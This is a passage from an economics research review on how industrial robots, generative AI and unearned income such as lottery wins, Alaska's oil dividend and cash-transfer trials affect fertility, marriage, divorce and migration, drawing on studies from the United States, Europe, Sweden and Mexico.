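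Men's incomes fell by 5.8% and women's by 1.6%, though the drop for women could be due to chance. The income gap between men and women narrowed by 4.2%, and more women joined the labor force. Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024) found in *Robots, gender economic opportunities and household adjustment* that robots also narrowed gender gaps in income, working hours and labor force participation in China. This fits the marriage-market theory described earlier, in which women gain less from marrying when men's earnings fall.

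Employment rose among both men and women in American regions with more robots. Anelli and colleagues think factory workers lost well-paid jobs while service industries created lower-paid ones. This may be why robots did not clearly lower total births. Chinese imports did lower them, but they also left more young people without any job.

Births within marriage fell mainly among women aged 30 and over, while births outside marriage rose more among younger women. Among teenagers, total births rose by about 8 per 1,000, from an average of 28. Teenage births are now too rare for a similar shock to raise them as much, so total births across all ages would be more likely to fall.

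To see whether the changes lasted, Anelli and colleagues looked at women aged 45 and over. In more exposed regions, married women had 3.7% fewer children and unmarried women had 21% more. But the survey did not record when these women had been married. A woman who had two children while married and later divorced counts as an unmarried mother of two, so the rise in divorce could explain part of the difference.

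### Small and uneven effects across Europe

*Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) studied 135 regions in Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Poland and Czechia. Robots lowered the total fertility rate only in Italy, by about 0.0012 for each extra robot per 10,000 workers. A shock as large as the American one would lower it by about 0.02 children per woman. Even this result is weak, because six of the study's 35 estimated average effects were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce three or four. The 35 effects count each age group separately and treat Poland and Czechia as one country.

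Differences within countries were larger. In Germany, robots lowered fertility most in regions with few highly educated people. The effect shrank as the share of highly educated people rose and, according to the published estimates, disappeared when they made up about a third of the population. Robots also lowered fertility more in industrial regions of Germany and the UK. In France, however, they raised fertility in less educated regions. In Poland and Czechia, they slightly raised births among women in their late thirties, possibly because firms have less reason to replace workers where wages are low.

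The researchers expected fertility to fall most where men held most of the factory jobs. It did in the UK, but in Germany, France and Italy fertility fell more where women held a larger share of those jobs. They suggest women may have left factories sooner for service jobs, many of which were insecure. They also cite evidence that robots widened the gender pay gap in Europe, because men in medium- and high-skilled jobs gained most. In the United States the gap narrowed, so the American results may depend as much on which jobs men and women held as on the robots.

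Robots may also affect when women have children. *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, by Costanzo, covers 59 regions in seven European countries between 2000 and 2021. It finds no effect on the average age at first birth overall, but the effect varied with local education. In regions with an above-average share of women who had finished secondary school but not gone to university, each extra robot per 1,000 workers delayed first births by 0.22 years more than elsewhere. In regions with many low-educated or highly educated women, robots brought first births forward by about 0.25 years compared with other regions.

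Those figures are differences between regions. The full effect is smaller. First births came less than a month later in the regions with many medium-educated women and about seven weeks earlier in the others. Costanzo argues that robots took over routine jobs held by people with medium levels of education and created jobs for people with higher and lower levels.

Costanzo's simulations compare uncertainty about future pay with the expectation that it will fall, the two reasons for delay described earlier. Greater uncertainty changed the age at first birth by less than 0.01 years, while a 5% change in employment changed it by 0.1 to 0.3 years. But he based the size of the uncertainty on stock-market volatility during the dot-com bubble, which is a poor guide to how much a 25-year-old worries about her job.

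### Sweden, where researchers could follow individuals

A region's birth rate can stay the same while some people have more children and others have fewer. Matysiak and her colleagues avoided this problem by using individual records from Swedish population registers for people aged 18 to 45 between 1994 and 2017. By 2017, Sweden's car industry had gained 596 robots for every 10,000 workers it had employed in 1993.

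The study covers people who had a job in an industry with robots and, separately, people who had left such an industry and were out of work. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the risk of an event after a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure with the risk before it. A ratio of 0.90 means the risk is 10% lower. All the figures use Finnish robots as the instrument, and standard errors are in parentheses.

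| Group | First birth, women | First birth, men | Divorce, women | Divorce, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work, all | 0.98 (0.04) | 0.94 (0.04) | 1.02 (0.02) | 1.03 (0.02) |
| In work, up to upper secondary school | 1.01 (0.05) | 0.91 (0.05) | 1.08 (0.02) | 1.08 (0.02) |
| In work, further education but no degree | 0.95 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.05) | 1.05 (0.02) | 0.94 (0.03) |
| In work, with a degree | 1.05 (0.04) | 1.06 (0.06) | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.82 (0.03) |
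| Out of work after leaving an industry with robots | 0.88 (0.07) | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.95 (0.06) | 1.07 (0.05) |

Robots had small average effects on first births among employed people. Men with the least education became 9% less likely to have a first child, and men with degrees 6% more likely, but both estimates are within two standard errors of zero. Estimates made without the instrument are similar and much more precise (6% less likely and 5% more likely), but they could reflect something else that affected both robot use and births, such as rising demand for an industry's products.

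The evidence on divorce is stronger. Graduates became 17% to 18% less likely to divorce, while people with the least education became 8% more likely to. Women with degrees also became 7% more likely to have a second child, with a standard error of 2 points. Robots seem to have made family life more stable for graduates, whose skills became more valuable.

Matysiak and her colleagues don't report statistical significance, because their data cover the whole population. But the standard errors still matter for judging whether robots caused the differences, because the registers show what happened under only one of the possible patterns of robot adoption across industries and over time.

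The effects were larger among people who had left industries with robots and were out of work. For each standard deviation of robot exposure in their old industry, women were 12% less likely to have a first child and men 17% less likely. The estimate for men is clearly statistically significant, but the one for women falls just short. These men were also 13% less likely to marry. The instrument accounts for why industries adopted robots, but not for why some workers left and stayed out of work. Poor health, for example, could keep people from both working and having children.

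### Why the national effect looks small

Sweden's total fertility rate fell 14%, from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.71 just before the pandemic. Matysiak and her colleagues consider robots' contribution to this decline negligible. The effects on people in work were small, mostly limited to manufacturing, and partly canceled out between more and less educated workers. The effects were larger for people out of work, but workers displaced by robots usually find another job.

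If 2% of childless adults were out of work after leaving an industry that uses robots, and each was 15% less likely to have a first child, first births nationwide would fall by only roughly 0.3%.

Their reasoning has a gap, though. A welder who loses his job at a car plant and finds work in a shop counts as unexposed to robots, because his new industry has none. The researchers note that displaced workers often end up in worse jobs. If those jobs lead people to have fewer children, the study would not detect the effect, and it would even include these workers in the comparison group.

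Sweden's strong unions and generous benefits may also have softened the effects. Until 2011 the registers did not identify unmarried couples living together, so robots might have led some couples to live together instead of marrying without this showing up in the data.

Robots are also unlikely to be the main reason for the fall in American births. Births fell at a similar pace among women with and without degrees, according to the research brief reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies. If robots mostly hurt less educated workers and helped graduates, births should have held up better among graduates.

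### Whether generative AI will delay more births

Despite these small effects, Matysiak and her colleagues expect generative AI to cause "further substantial postponement of family formation." Their first reason is that AI will make robots cheaper and more capable, so robots will spread beyond factories. Their second is that AI seems to limit job openings for young people, whose early careers strongly affect when they start families.

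Cheaper robots might not reduce births much. If they had the same effects as existing ones, they would mainly widen the gap between more and less educated people. They could do more harm if they replaced workers in shops, warehouses and other places that hired people who had lost factory jobs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that most research so far covers industrial robots, so there is little evidence on robots that do these other jobs.

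The argument about young people is more plausible, but the Swedish study did not test it. A graduate who never gets a first job has no former industry, so the study could not measure their exposure to robots. Its results for people who had left industries with robots are the closest substitute. In the American payroll records described earlier, about one in nine workers aged 22 to 25 is missing. If all of these missing workers were 12% to 17% less likely to have a first child, first births in their age group would fall by 1% to 2%.

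The decline could be larger if the missing young workers had no work at all. In the Swedish models without the instrument, women with jobs were 1.76 times as likely to have a first child as women without jobs, and men with jobs were twice as likely as men without. If one young adult in nine went from having a job to not having one, first births in the age group would fall by about 5% or 6%. This estimate is probably too high, because people without jobs differ from those with jobs in other ways, and many of the missing young workers will have found work elsewhere.

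These figures don't show how many births would only be postponed. The Swedish researchers measured the risk of having a child at a given time, not how many children people eventually had. Where robots had the clearest effects in Germany and Italy, they mostly lowered births among women in their twenties, with no consistent recovery at older ages.

### What could carry over and what could reverse

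The finding most likely to hold for AI is that people whose prospects worsen form fewer or less stable families, while those whose prospects improve do the opposite. The average effect could again be close to zero even if the effects differ greatly between groups.

Generative AI could reverse the pattern by education. Robots replaced routine manual work and made many graduates more valuable, but AI can do some of the work young graduates are trained to do. If it lowers their chances of steady work, first births may fall most among people who gained from robots. Older graduates might still benefit, as they did in Sweden, and could become less likely to divorce.

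The effect on marriage could also reverse. Robots in the United States reduced men's incomes more than women's, whereas AI seems to threaten women's jobs at least as much as men's. If women's earnings fall relative to men's, women would gain more from marrying, and more births might take place within marriage. Shourian (2025) found that higher relative wages made women less likely to have any children, and that this effect was largest among young, highly skilled women. If the effect works in reverse, lower relative wages could lead these women to have children earlier.

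The results from Germany, France and Italy cast doubt on this, because fertility there fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs.

Many American factory workers could move into service jobs, which grew in number as robots spread. Generative AI can do much of the office work in those service industries. If displaced office workers can't find other jobs as easily as factory workers did, AI's effect on births could be larger than any effect researchers have found for robots.

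## Whether income without work would restore births

If AI does much of the work that people are now paid for, households could still live on dividends or government payments. The earlier budget equation implies that such income should raise births by more than an equally large pay rise, because a pay rise also increases the earnings that parents lose by caring for a child.

But payments could replace the income from a job without replacing its other benefits. A job can make people confident that they will still have money in ten years, and it can make them, especially men, more attractive as partners.

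### Lottery winners

Lotteries are the best test of money alone, because chance decides who gets it. In *Fortunate Families*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) compared Swedish lottery players, aged 18 to 44 at the time, who had the same chance of winning a large prize but won different amounts. Most of the roughly 88,000 cases involve small prizes or none, but 545 involve prizes of at least a million kronor after tax (about $140,000, or between five and six years of a typical Swede's disposable income).

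For each million kronor they won, unmarried men became 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, a relative rise of 30%. After ten years, male winners had 0.056 more children per million kronor, a rise of about 14%. Women's marriages and births also rose, but by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. For both sexes together, the gain was 0.033 children, with a standard error of 0.017.

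The difference between men and women is uncertain and appears mainly among winners over 35, an age when women's fertility is falling faster than men's. Married women who won were about twice as likely to divorce within two years, but the difference was no longer clear after ten years. The money may have helped some of them leave marriages that were already ending.

The rise in marriages among male lottery winners seems to come mostly from those with below-median incomes. This is evidence against the view that only a job can make a man marriageable, although most of these men had both a job and a prize, since winners reduced their work only modestly. Becker's theory of marriage doesn't predict the rise, because a prize doesn't change what either partner could earn. Cesarini and colleagues think it is better explained by the sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer's argument that men delay marriage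 until their long-term prospects are clear.

Lottery winnings and earnings from work seem to affect births in the same direction for men, but they may not for women. Many of the other studies that Cesarini and colleagues reviewed found that women had fewer children when their earnings rose. Income without work may therefore lead women to have more children than a higher wage would, as the budget equation suggests.

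The effect is small, though. Spread over 20 years, a million kronor could provide about a third of a typical income each year. Under Yango's formula, that would raise the number of children by about a third, but births rose by only about 8% in the ten years after the Swedish lottery draws.

American results are weaker still. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2022), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility*, used tax records to follow winners of state lotteries. Single winners were more likely to marry, and winners overall had children slightly sooner but hardly any more in total. Cesarini and colleagues combined these results with their own and with a study from Taiwan, and estimate that an extra $100,000 leads to about 0.01 more children within five years.

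An 1832 land lottery in the state of Georgia had a larger effect. The state gave away plots worth about five years of an unskilled worker's pay, and winners had 0.18 more children than losers. But children could soon help with farm work, so the result is weak evidence about families today.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays a yearly dividend to almost every resident, unlike a lottery, which makes a few people richer than their neighbors. The state has paid it since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend has ranged from about $300 to more than $2,000 per person, and it was $1,702 in 2024.

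In *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly (2020) found that the dividend raised births, particularly among women aged 20 to 44. In a later version, they estimated the increase at about 13% in the first years. In *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, Luo and Zhou (2026) asked how many of these births would have happened later anyway.

Luo and Zhou grouped women by age and year of birth and compared the change in births in Alaska with the change in other states. They split each group's result into two parts:

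change in yearly births per woman = generation effect + age effect

The age effects add up to zero over a woman's life, so they can only move births from one age to another. The generation effect applies in each of the 30 years from age 15 to 44, so an effect of 0.0033 births a year would raise completed fertility by about 0.1 children per woman.

Much of the increase came from a change in timing, as women had more births in their early twenties and fewer in their thirties. The first generations to receive the dividend had about 0.1 more children per woman, with the largest gains among women born in the late 1960s. Luo and Zhou project an effect close to zero for women now entering their childbearing years.

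These estimates depend on only six years of data from before the dividend, when construction of an oil pipeline was drawing workers to Alaska. They also assume that the dividend shifted the timing of births in the same way for every generation.

Children receive the dividend too. At the 2024 rate, a child's dividends would total about $30,000 by age 18. The dividend therefore works partly as a child benefit, which lowers the cost of each child, and the study can't separate this effect from that of the parents' own dividends.

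The dividend is also too small to live on. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend didn't reduce employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

### Casino payments

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina distributes half of its casino revenue to its members. A member who received every payment until 2006 would have collected about $100,000, or roughly $9,000 a year.

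*Casino-based cash transfers and fertility among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians* (Singh, Gemmill and Bruckner, 2023) compared conceptions in the months just after a payment with those in other months. It used births to white women in the same counties, who received no payments, to account for seasonal and local changes. Among Cherokee women aged 20 and over, conceptions that led to a birth were about 18% above average one month after a payment and nearly as high after three months. The increase came mainly from first births.

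The researchers attribute about 70 extra births to the 20 payments between 1996 and 2006. Because the increase covers only two months after each payment, the extra births are roughly 6% of all births to these women over the period. Some couples may simply have conceived in January instead of April. The method would also miss any steady rise in births throughout the year, so it could overstate or understate the total effect.

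The same payments may delay births if a girl's family receives them early enough. Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024) studied the children of Cherokee women whose families had received the money when the women were young. The children had higher test scores, apparently in part because their mothers had stayed in education longer and had children later.

Casino payments to three Michigan tribes led people to work less, which makes this case a closer match for a future with little work. The abstract of a study of the payments, quoted in Turtle Talk's *Tribal Gaming Per Cap Payments May Decrease Labor Productivity and Increase Fertility* (2013), reports only "weak evidence" of higher fertility, and only in one tribe, the Saginaw Chippewa.

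### Guaranteed-income trials

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's Sam Altman started, ran the largest recent American trial. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 when they joined.

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found no effect of the transfers on births or on how much people wanted a pregnancy. Its analysis of birth records ruled out an increase of more than 0.02 children per person. A later paper on the same trial, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), found no overall effect on household stability.

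These results are consistent with the Swedish ones. Over three years, the first group received $34,200 more than the second, about a quarter of a million kronor. If the effect is proportional to the payment, the five-year Swedish estimate of 0.029 children per million kronor implies an increase of about 0.007 children, far below what the trial could detect. A trial would need roughly 50,000 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

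Another trial, Baby's First Years, gave low-income mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after they had a baby. The larger payment raised household income by about 18%. *A Research Note on Unconditional Cash Transfers and Fertility* (Costanzo, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports that after three years, 25.8% of the mothers who received the larger payment had given birth again, compared with 23.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the participants were already mothers, whereas in North Carolina the payments mainly increased first births.

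Results from other trials differ. In Chelsea, Massachusetts, $400 a month for nine months during the pandemic increased pregnancies. In the 1970s, the US government tested a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. Births fell at one site and didn't change at another, while results at a third were mixed.

### Income, security and standing

None of these studies examined a permanent income that replaced a job. The Norwegian closures described earlier come closer, because benefits replaced much of the lost pay. The table compares what changed in each case.

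| Evidence | What changed | What mostly stayed the same | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | Winners' wealth, by a large and lasting amount | Winners' jobs, other people's wealth | 0.033 more children per million kronor after ten years |
| Alaska's dividend | Everyone's income, by a small but lasting amount | Employment, residents' incomes relative to each other | About 0.1 more children per woman in early generations, near zero in recent ones |
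| OpenResearch trial | Some people's income, for three years | Other people's incomes, long-term security | No detectable change |
| Norwegian closures | Jobs | Much of household income | About 5% fewer childless couples conceived within three years after the woman's job loss |

The lottery studies best separate the effect of money from that of wages, but a large prize also makes people more secure and more attractive as partners. The OpenResearch trial provided income without lasting security, and births didn't noticeably change. Security may matter more than income, or the payments may have been too small to affect births.

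The Norwegian results suggest that births depend on something about a job besides its current pay, such as security. But none of these studies separates the effect of a job's pay from its effect on a person's standing.

The Finnish and Swedish results together suggest how much money might offset the effect of job loss on births. Finnish women who lost their jobs had about 0.04 fewer children each. If money raised births as much as lottery wins did for Swedish men and women combined, offsetting that drop would take about $170,000 per woman. Even that might not be enough, because the lottery had no clear effect on women's births.

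### The cost of an extra birth

Dividing the Swedish prize by its effect gives a cost of about $4 million per additional child. The combined estimate from Sweden, Taiwan and the United States implies about $10 million. In Alaska, long-term residents have each received more than $50,000 since 1982. If a couple receives $100,000 and has 0.1 more children as a result, each additional child costs $1 million, or far more if the effect on recent generations is close to zero. These payments also help people in other ways, so only part of the money should be counted as the cost of additional births.

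Baby bonuses and child benefits should cost less per extra birth, because only people who have children receive them. But governments also pay for all the births that would have happened anyway. If a government pays a bonus of *B* for every birth and births rise by a fraction *e*, then:

cost per extra birth = *B*(1 + *e*)/*e*

If a $20,000 bonus raises births by 2%, the government pays 102 bonuses for every two extra births, or $1.02 million per extra birth. If half of those extra births would have happened a few years later anyway, each birth that would not otherwise have happened costs about twice as much.

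*e* is hard to measure, as South Korea shows. Births there rose 6.7% in 2025. If a $20,000 bonus had caused the whole rise, each extra birth would have cost about $320,000. If it had caused only a fifth, each would have cost about $1.5 million. One year's increase isn't enough to tell how much of the rise payments caused, or how many of the births would otherwise have come later.

Subsidized childcare can be expensive too. If Kearney and Levine's $280 billion figure for the United States is a yearly cost, it comes to about $6 million per extra birth.

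### Why the Gulf states are a weak comparison

Fertility in the oil-rich Gulf states has fallen a long way since the 1970s, so public wealth doesn't keep birth rates from declining. Citizens' lives there may resemble life without much need to work, because their governments share oil income with them through cheap services, housing support and well-paid public jobs, while foreigners do much of the other work.

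The comparison can't show what would have happened without the money. Women's education rose quickly over the same period, and child deaths fell. National birth rates also often include foreign residents, who don't receive the same benefits as citizens. Most importantly, many citizens receive their share of the oil income as a government salary. Even if the work is light, the job provides security and standing, so these countries don't show what happens when people have income without work.

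### When everyone is paid and few people work

A payment can help the people who receive it to marry without increasing the total number of marriages. Suppose a town has 100 single men and 80 single women, and the women marry the 80 richest men. If the man ranked 90th wins a lottery, he marries and someone else doesn't. If all 100 men receive the same prize, the same 80 men marry. If the women instead want a husband with at least $30,000 a year, and only 60 men have that much, paying everyone could raise the number of marriages from 60 to 80.

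Cesarini and colleagues can't tell which of these is closer to the truth, and they note that their results may overstate the effect of making everyone richer. Alaska's dividend didn't make any resident richer than another, yet births rose at first. This suggests that relative wealth isn't the only thing that matters, although the payments for children may explain some of the rise.

A large payment to everyone could also raise rents, especially where builders can't easily add homes, and the taxes to fund it would reduce some people's incomes. A trial with 3,000 participants spread over many towns is too small to change rents or taxes, and its participants still live among people who work. If most adults had no job, being without one might no longer make a man a less attractive partner, or having one of the few remaining jobs might matter even more. People might also doubt that a future government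 would keep paying.

A better trial would cover whole towns where a large employer was closing. In half of them, chosen at random, the government would pay every displaced worker their old salary for life. If births fell less in the paid towns than in the others, income and security would be helping to keep births up. If births in the paid towns still fell compared with similar towns that had lost no employer, the loss of something else about work would be lowering them.

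No government seems likely to run such a trial soon, but researchers could learn more from the Cherokee payments. Women who were in their twenties when the payments began in 1996 are now in their fifties. Researchers could compare the total number of children these women had with the number born to women of the same age in similar tribes that made no payments. This would show whether the extra births made families larger or only came earlier.

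## How automation moves people between regions and countries

Job losses can also change a population by changing where people live, and this happens much faster than any effect through births. A country that admits 50,000 people aged 25 has 50,000 more potential workers that same year. But migration doesn't increase the total number of workers, because the countries these people leave lose as many as the new country gains.

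### Why robots slowed population growth and Chinese imports did not

In *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) compared how the working-age populations of 722 American local labor markets responded to industrial robots and to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2015. They used a shift-share design for both. The regions with the most robots mostly differed from those with the most import competition, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately.

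A region's working-age population grew by 0.78 percentage points less per decade for each extra robot per 1,000 workers. Average growth was 9.3%. Chinese imports had no clear effect on population, even though they also eliminated many factory jobs.

Tax records, which show when people change address, indicate that fewer people moved into areas that added robots, while departures did not rise. Departures to places less than 300 miles away even became less common. With fewer newcomers looking for homes, house prices were about 3.5% lower for each extra robot per 1,000 workers.

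Faber and his colleagues trace the difference between the effects of robots and imports to jobs outside manufacturing. Employment also fell in shops, construction and business services where robots spread, perhaps because displaced factory workers had less to spend. Where Chinese imports grew, employers outside manufacturing if anything hired more people, possibly because imported parts lowered their costs.

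Service jobs affect migration more than factory jobs because many go to educated people, who move more readily. When robots reduced employment by 1% among people with at least some college education, the number of such people in the region fell by 0.60%. Among people with less education, the equivalent fall was 0.27%. Robots slowed population growth only in regions whose neighbors had many educated residents, who might otherwise have moved in.

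Anelli and colleagues found that employment rose in regions with more robots, which conflicts with this explanation. Their study covers only 2005 to 2016, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Generative AI mostly affects educated office workers, so it could change where people live more than Chinese imports did, if some cities still have jobs. The people affected may again be those who would otherwise have moved in. Firms in the ADP payroll records hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, so a graduate who would once have moved to a city for her first job may stay in her hometown.

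### How moving changes births

A region has fewer births when young adults leave or stop arriving, even if everyone has as many children as before. Suppose 8% of a town's 2,000 women aged 20 to 39 have a baby each year, which makes 160 births. If 300 of these women move away and the rest have children at the same rate, births fall by 15%, to 136. The town's total fertility rate need not change. After 20 years the town has had 480 fewer children, about half of them girls, so the number of potential mothers starts to shrink again.

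The country loses far fewer births than the town, which loses 24 a year. If the 300 women move to a city where 6% of women have a baby each year, and they have babies at that rate too, they will have 18 a year, so the country loses six.

Robots in the United States probably affected local births less than this example suggests, because the number of young adults fell least when employment fell. A 1% fall in employment reduced the number of people aged 18 to 30 by 0.27%, compared with 0.57% for those aged 31 to 50, many of whom have already had their children.

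Migration also makes the regional studies of births described earlier harder to interpret. Robots reduced the number of educated people moving into a region, and educated people are more likely to be married, so births within marriage could fall there even if no couple changed its plans. But this can explain only a small part of the 12% fall that Anelli and colleagues found, because the rise in robots behind that figure would leave the working-age population about 1.5% smaller after a decade.

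Comparing regions can also exaggerate a shock's effect when people move between them. If 24 births move from one region to another, the gap grows by 48, but the total stays the same. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of regional exposure to AI and other technology, warns that migration and commuting can bias its estimates in this way and recommends that future research model them directly.

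Places that attract migrants show the opposite of the town's decline. *Migration-Driven Demographic Changes* (2026) found that in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, a one-point rise in a municipality's exposure to international migration was associated with 6.5% more births and a drop of 0.42 percentage points in the share of residents aged 65 and over.

### American robots and Mexican jobs

Automation in one country can also eliminate jobs in another. Since 1965, Mexican plants called maquiladoras have imported parts without paying tariffs, assembled them and exported the finished goods, mostly to the United States. Robots can do much of this assembly, which gives American firms less reason to send it abroad.

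Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, measured how exposed 1,805 Mexican local labor markets were to American robots between 1990 and 2015. An area counted as highly exposed if its export plants were in industries where American firms had installed many robots and had relied heavily on Mexican imports. In an area with average exposure, American robots reduced growth in the share of working-age people with a job by 0.43 percentage points over the 25 years. That adds up to about 270,000 jobs nationwide, or slightly more than one for each robot in the United States. The losses came after 2000 and were larger among men and largest among machine operators with little education.

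The working-age population of exposed areas also grew more slowly, by about 1% per decade at average exposure. But this estimate shrinks by more than half, and is no longer statistically significant, when Faber allows each area its own long-run trend. The data can't show whether people left for the United States, moved elsewhere in Mexico or never came to the area.

Even the job losses are disputed. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) studied Mexican municipalities between 2004 and 2014. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 American workers slowed the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%, but found no effect on wage employment. Faber defined exposure by where export industries were in 1990, before robots were common, so robots are less likely to have influenced his measure.

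### When technology attracts migrants

Automation can also increase the demand for migrants. Basso, Peri and Rahman (2017), in *Computerization and Immigration*, found that the computerization of routine tasks in the United States attracted immigrants, who increasingly worked in manual service jobs such as cleaning. Computers reduced the demand for clerks but raised it for analysts and service workers.

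Economists call this pattern polarization, because jobs grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale while those in the middle disappear. Among people born in the United States, polarization was weaker in places with more access to immigrants, according to Lehigh University's *Ahmed Rahman Examines How Technology, Lower-Skilled Immigrant Workers Impact Wage Distributions*. Rahman and his colleagues think this is partly because immigrants took many of the low-paid manual jobs, which pushed US-born workers toward better-paid ones.

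*The Impact of Technology on Migration to the United States* (Viollaz, Laguinge and Moroz, 2025), a World Bank paper, reports that nearly half of recent arrivals from Central America and the Dominican Republic who had jobs worked in production in 1970, but only 8% did in 2021. Construction is now their most common work. Their real wages rose by just 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2021.

Viollaz and her colleagues found no link between robot use in American regions and the total number of migrants arriving from these countries between 2000 and 2019. But in the second decade, each extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 60 fewer highly educated migrants in a local labor market. They don't claim that robots caused this, because factors such as immigration enforcement could affect both migration and firms' decisions to automate.

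### When machines replace migrants

The end of the Bracero program in 1964 shows how employers may respond when they lose access to migrant workers. The program had allowed Mexican men to do seasonal work on American farms. By ending it, the government excluded almost half a million of them, partly in the hope of raising pay and employment for American farmworkers.

*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had depended on these workers to different degrees. It found no sign that the exclusion raised farm wages or the employment of American workers, and it ruled out the wage increase that economic theory predicts if farming methods stay the same. Instead, farmers adopted technology that needed less labor and changed which crops they grew.

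Suppose a farm needs 100 pickers and loses 40. If it has no other way to bring in the harvest, it must raise pay until 40 more people apply. If it buys a machine that does the work of 40 pickers, or switches to a crop that needs only 60, it has no reason to pay more.

This is induced automation, and it took effect much faster than a fall in births could, because the workers disappeared almost at once. This also suggests that immigration policy could strengthen or weaken the link between low birth rates and automation. A country with few young people has less reason to automate if it can bring in workers from abroad.

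But the farmers had suitable machines or other crops to turn to, while a nursing home that can't find staff may have no similar alternative. It might close beds, and relatives would then have to provide the care, leaving them less time for paid work or for children of their own.

### Whether AI will reduce the demand for migrants

Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, expects AI to end the need for mass immigration. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he said there would be "more than enough jobs" for a country's own citizens, especially those with vocational training, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026). He made an exception for migrants with very specialized skills.

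The Bracero study supports him only where machines can do the migrants' work, and language models mostly can't. Viollaz and colleagues estimate that these models could affect 16% of the tasks of the median migrant from Central America and the Dominican Republic, compared with 44% for American workers. For AI to reduce demand for these migrants, displaced office workers would have to take jobs in construction, kitchens and cleaning. Some might, but they would probably want higher pay than migrants accept.

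But an older measure, which covers machines of all kinds, gives these same migrants an average automation risk of about 70%, the highest of any group in the study. They are therefore among the workers least at risk if AI can only do computer work, but among the most at risk if robots improve enough to lay bricks and clean rooms.

Karp's exception for specialized skills may also prove wrong. About half of recent migrants to the United States from other regions have completed a degree, and many work in management, computing or education. Language models can do more of this work than they can of a builder's, so AI could reduce demand first for the skilled migrants many governments try to attract.

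Aging countries will probably still need care workers, but how many depends on how much of the work machines take over. AI researchers estimated that machines could do 28% of unpaid care work at home within ten years. Suppose the same share applied to paid care in a country that will need 30% more hours of care by then. If every employer used the machines, the country would need about 6% fewer care workers than today. If employers saved only half as much labor, it would need about 12% more, while having fewer young people of its own to hire.

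### Countries that depend on office exports and remittances

AI could also make more people want to emigrate by eliminating jobs in their home countries. Workers in India and the Philippines, for example, answer many phone calls for companies in richer countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large call center in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 15%. At that rate, the same number of calls would require 13% fewer workers, and a program that handled calls without a human would replace far more.

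Murugan and his colleagues calculated exposure to AI for 141 countries by averaging the exposure scores of each country's occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Poor countries generally score lower because more of their people farm. Office and professional jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States but only 14% in India. A country with a low score can still have severe job losses in cities that depend on call centers, which are often where young people go to find work.

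Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's in 91% of the countries with separate figures for each sex. The gap is large in the Philippines, where exposure is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. If young women emigrate from there because AI has replaced their jobs, the country will lose their work and any children they go on to have abroad. In India, where more women work on farms, men's jobs are more exposed.

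Countries can also be exposed to AI through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Remittances came to 48% of Tajikistan's GDP in 2024, and most come from Russia. Based on domestic exposure alone, Tajikistan is more exposed to AI than about a fifth of countries, but when Murugan and colleagues include remittances, it is more exposed than about three-quarters.

This method probably overstates the danger, because it gives migrants the average exposure of the country where they work. Remittances equal about a quarter of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and most come from the United States. Viollaz and colleagues found that Central American migrants' jobs are much less exposed to language models than the average American job. A builder from Honduras may keep his job even as AI takes over office work, but he could have less money to send home if his clients lose their jobs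 and stop building.

Immigration policy currently appears to be a bigger threat to remittances than AI. Inter-American Dialogue's *Economic Incentives are Needed for Central America in 2026* (2025) forecast that remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean would grow by less than 2% in 2026, and attributed the slowdown mainly to deportations and a fall in migration. Researchers will have to separate any effect of AI on remittances from these changes.

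Losing export jobs or remittances would give people more reason to leave but less money to pay for the journey. The people who most want to go may lack the skills aging countries need. A call-center worker in Manila could become a caregiver in a richer country, but only if she can retrain and get a visa. If she has to stay, she would face the same decision about children as displaced workers elsewhere, probably with much less state support than the Finnish and Norwegian workers in the closure studies had.

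## Whether ageing, automation and births form a self-reinforcing loop

American farmers adapted quickly when they lost their Mexican workers in 1964. Job displacement can reinforce itself by lowering birth rates only if firms also adapt to the much more gradual labour shortage that results, and if their adaptation then puts other people out of work.

### What followed low birth rates in the past

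Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues looked for such a response over seven decades in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026). They measured births per 100 people, which fell worldwide from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. They compared each country's birth rate in 1950 with its economic growth from 1970 to 2020, since people start work at about 20. They used past births instead of actual changes in the workforce because workers move to places that are already growing.

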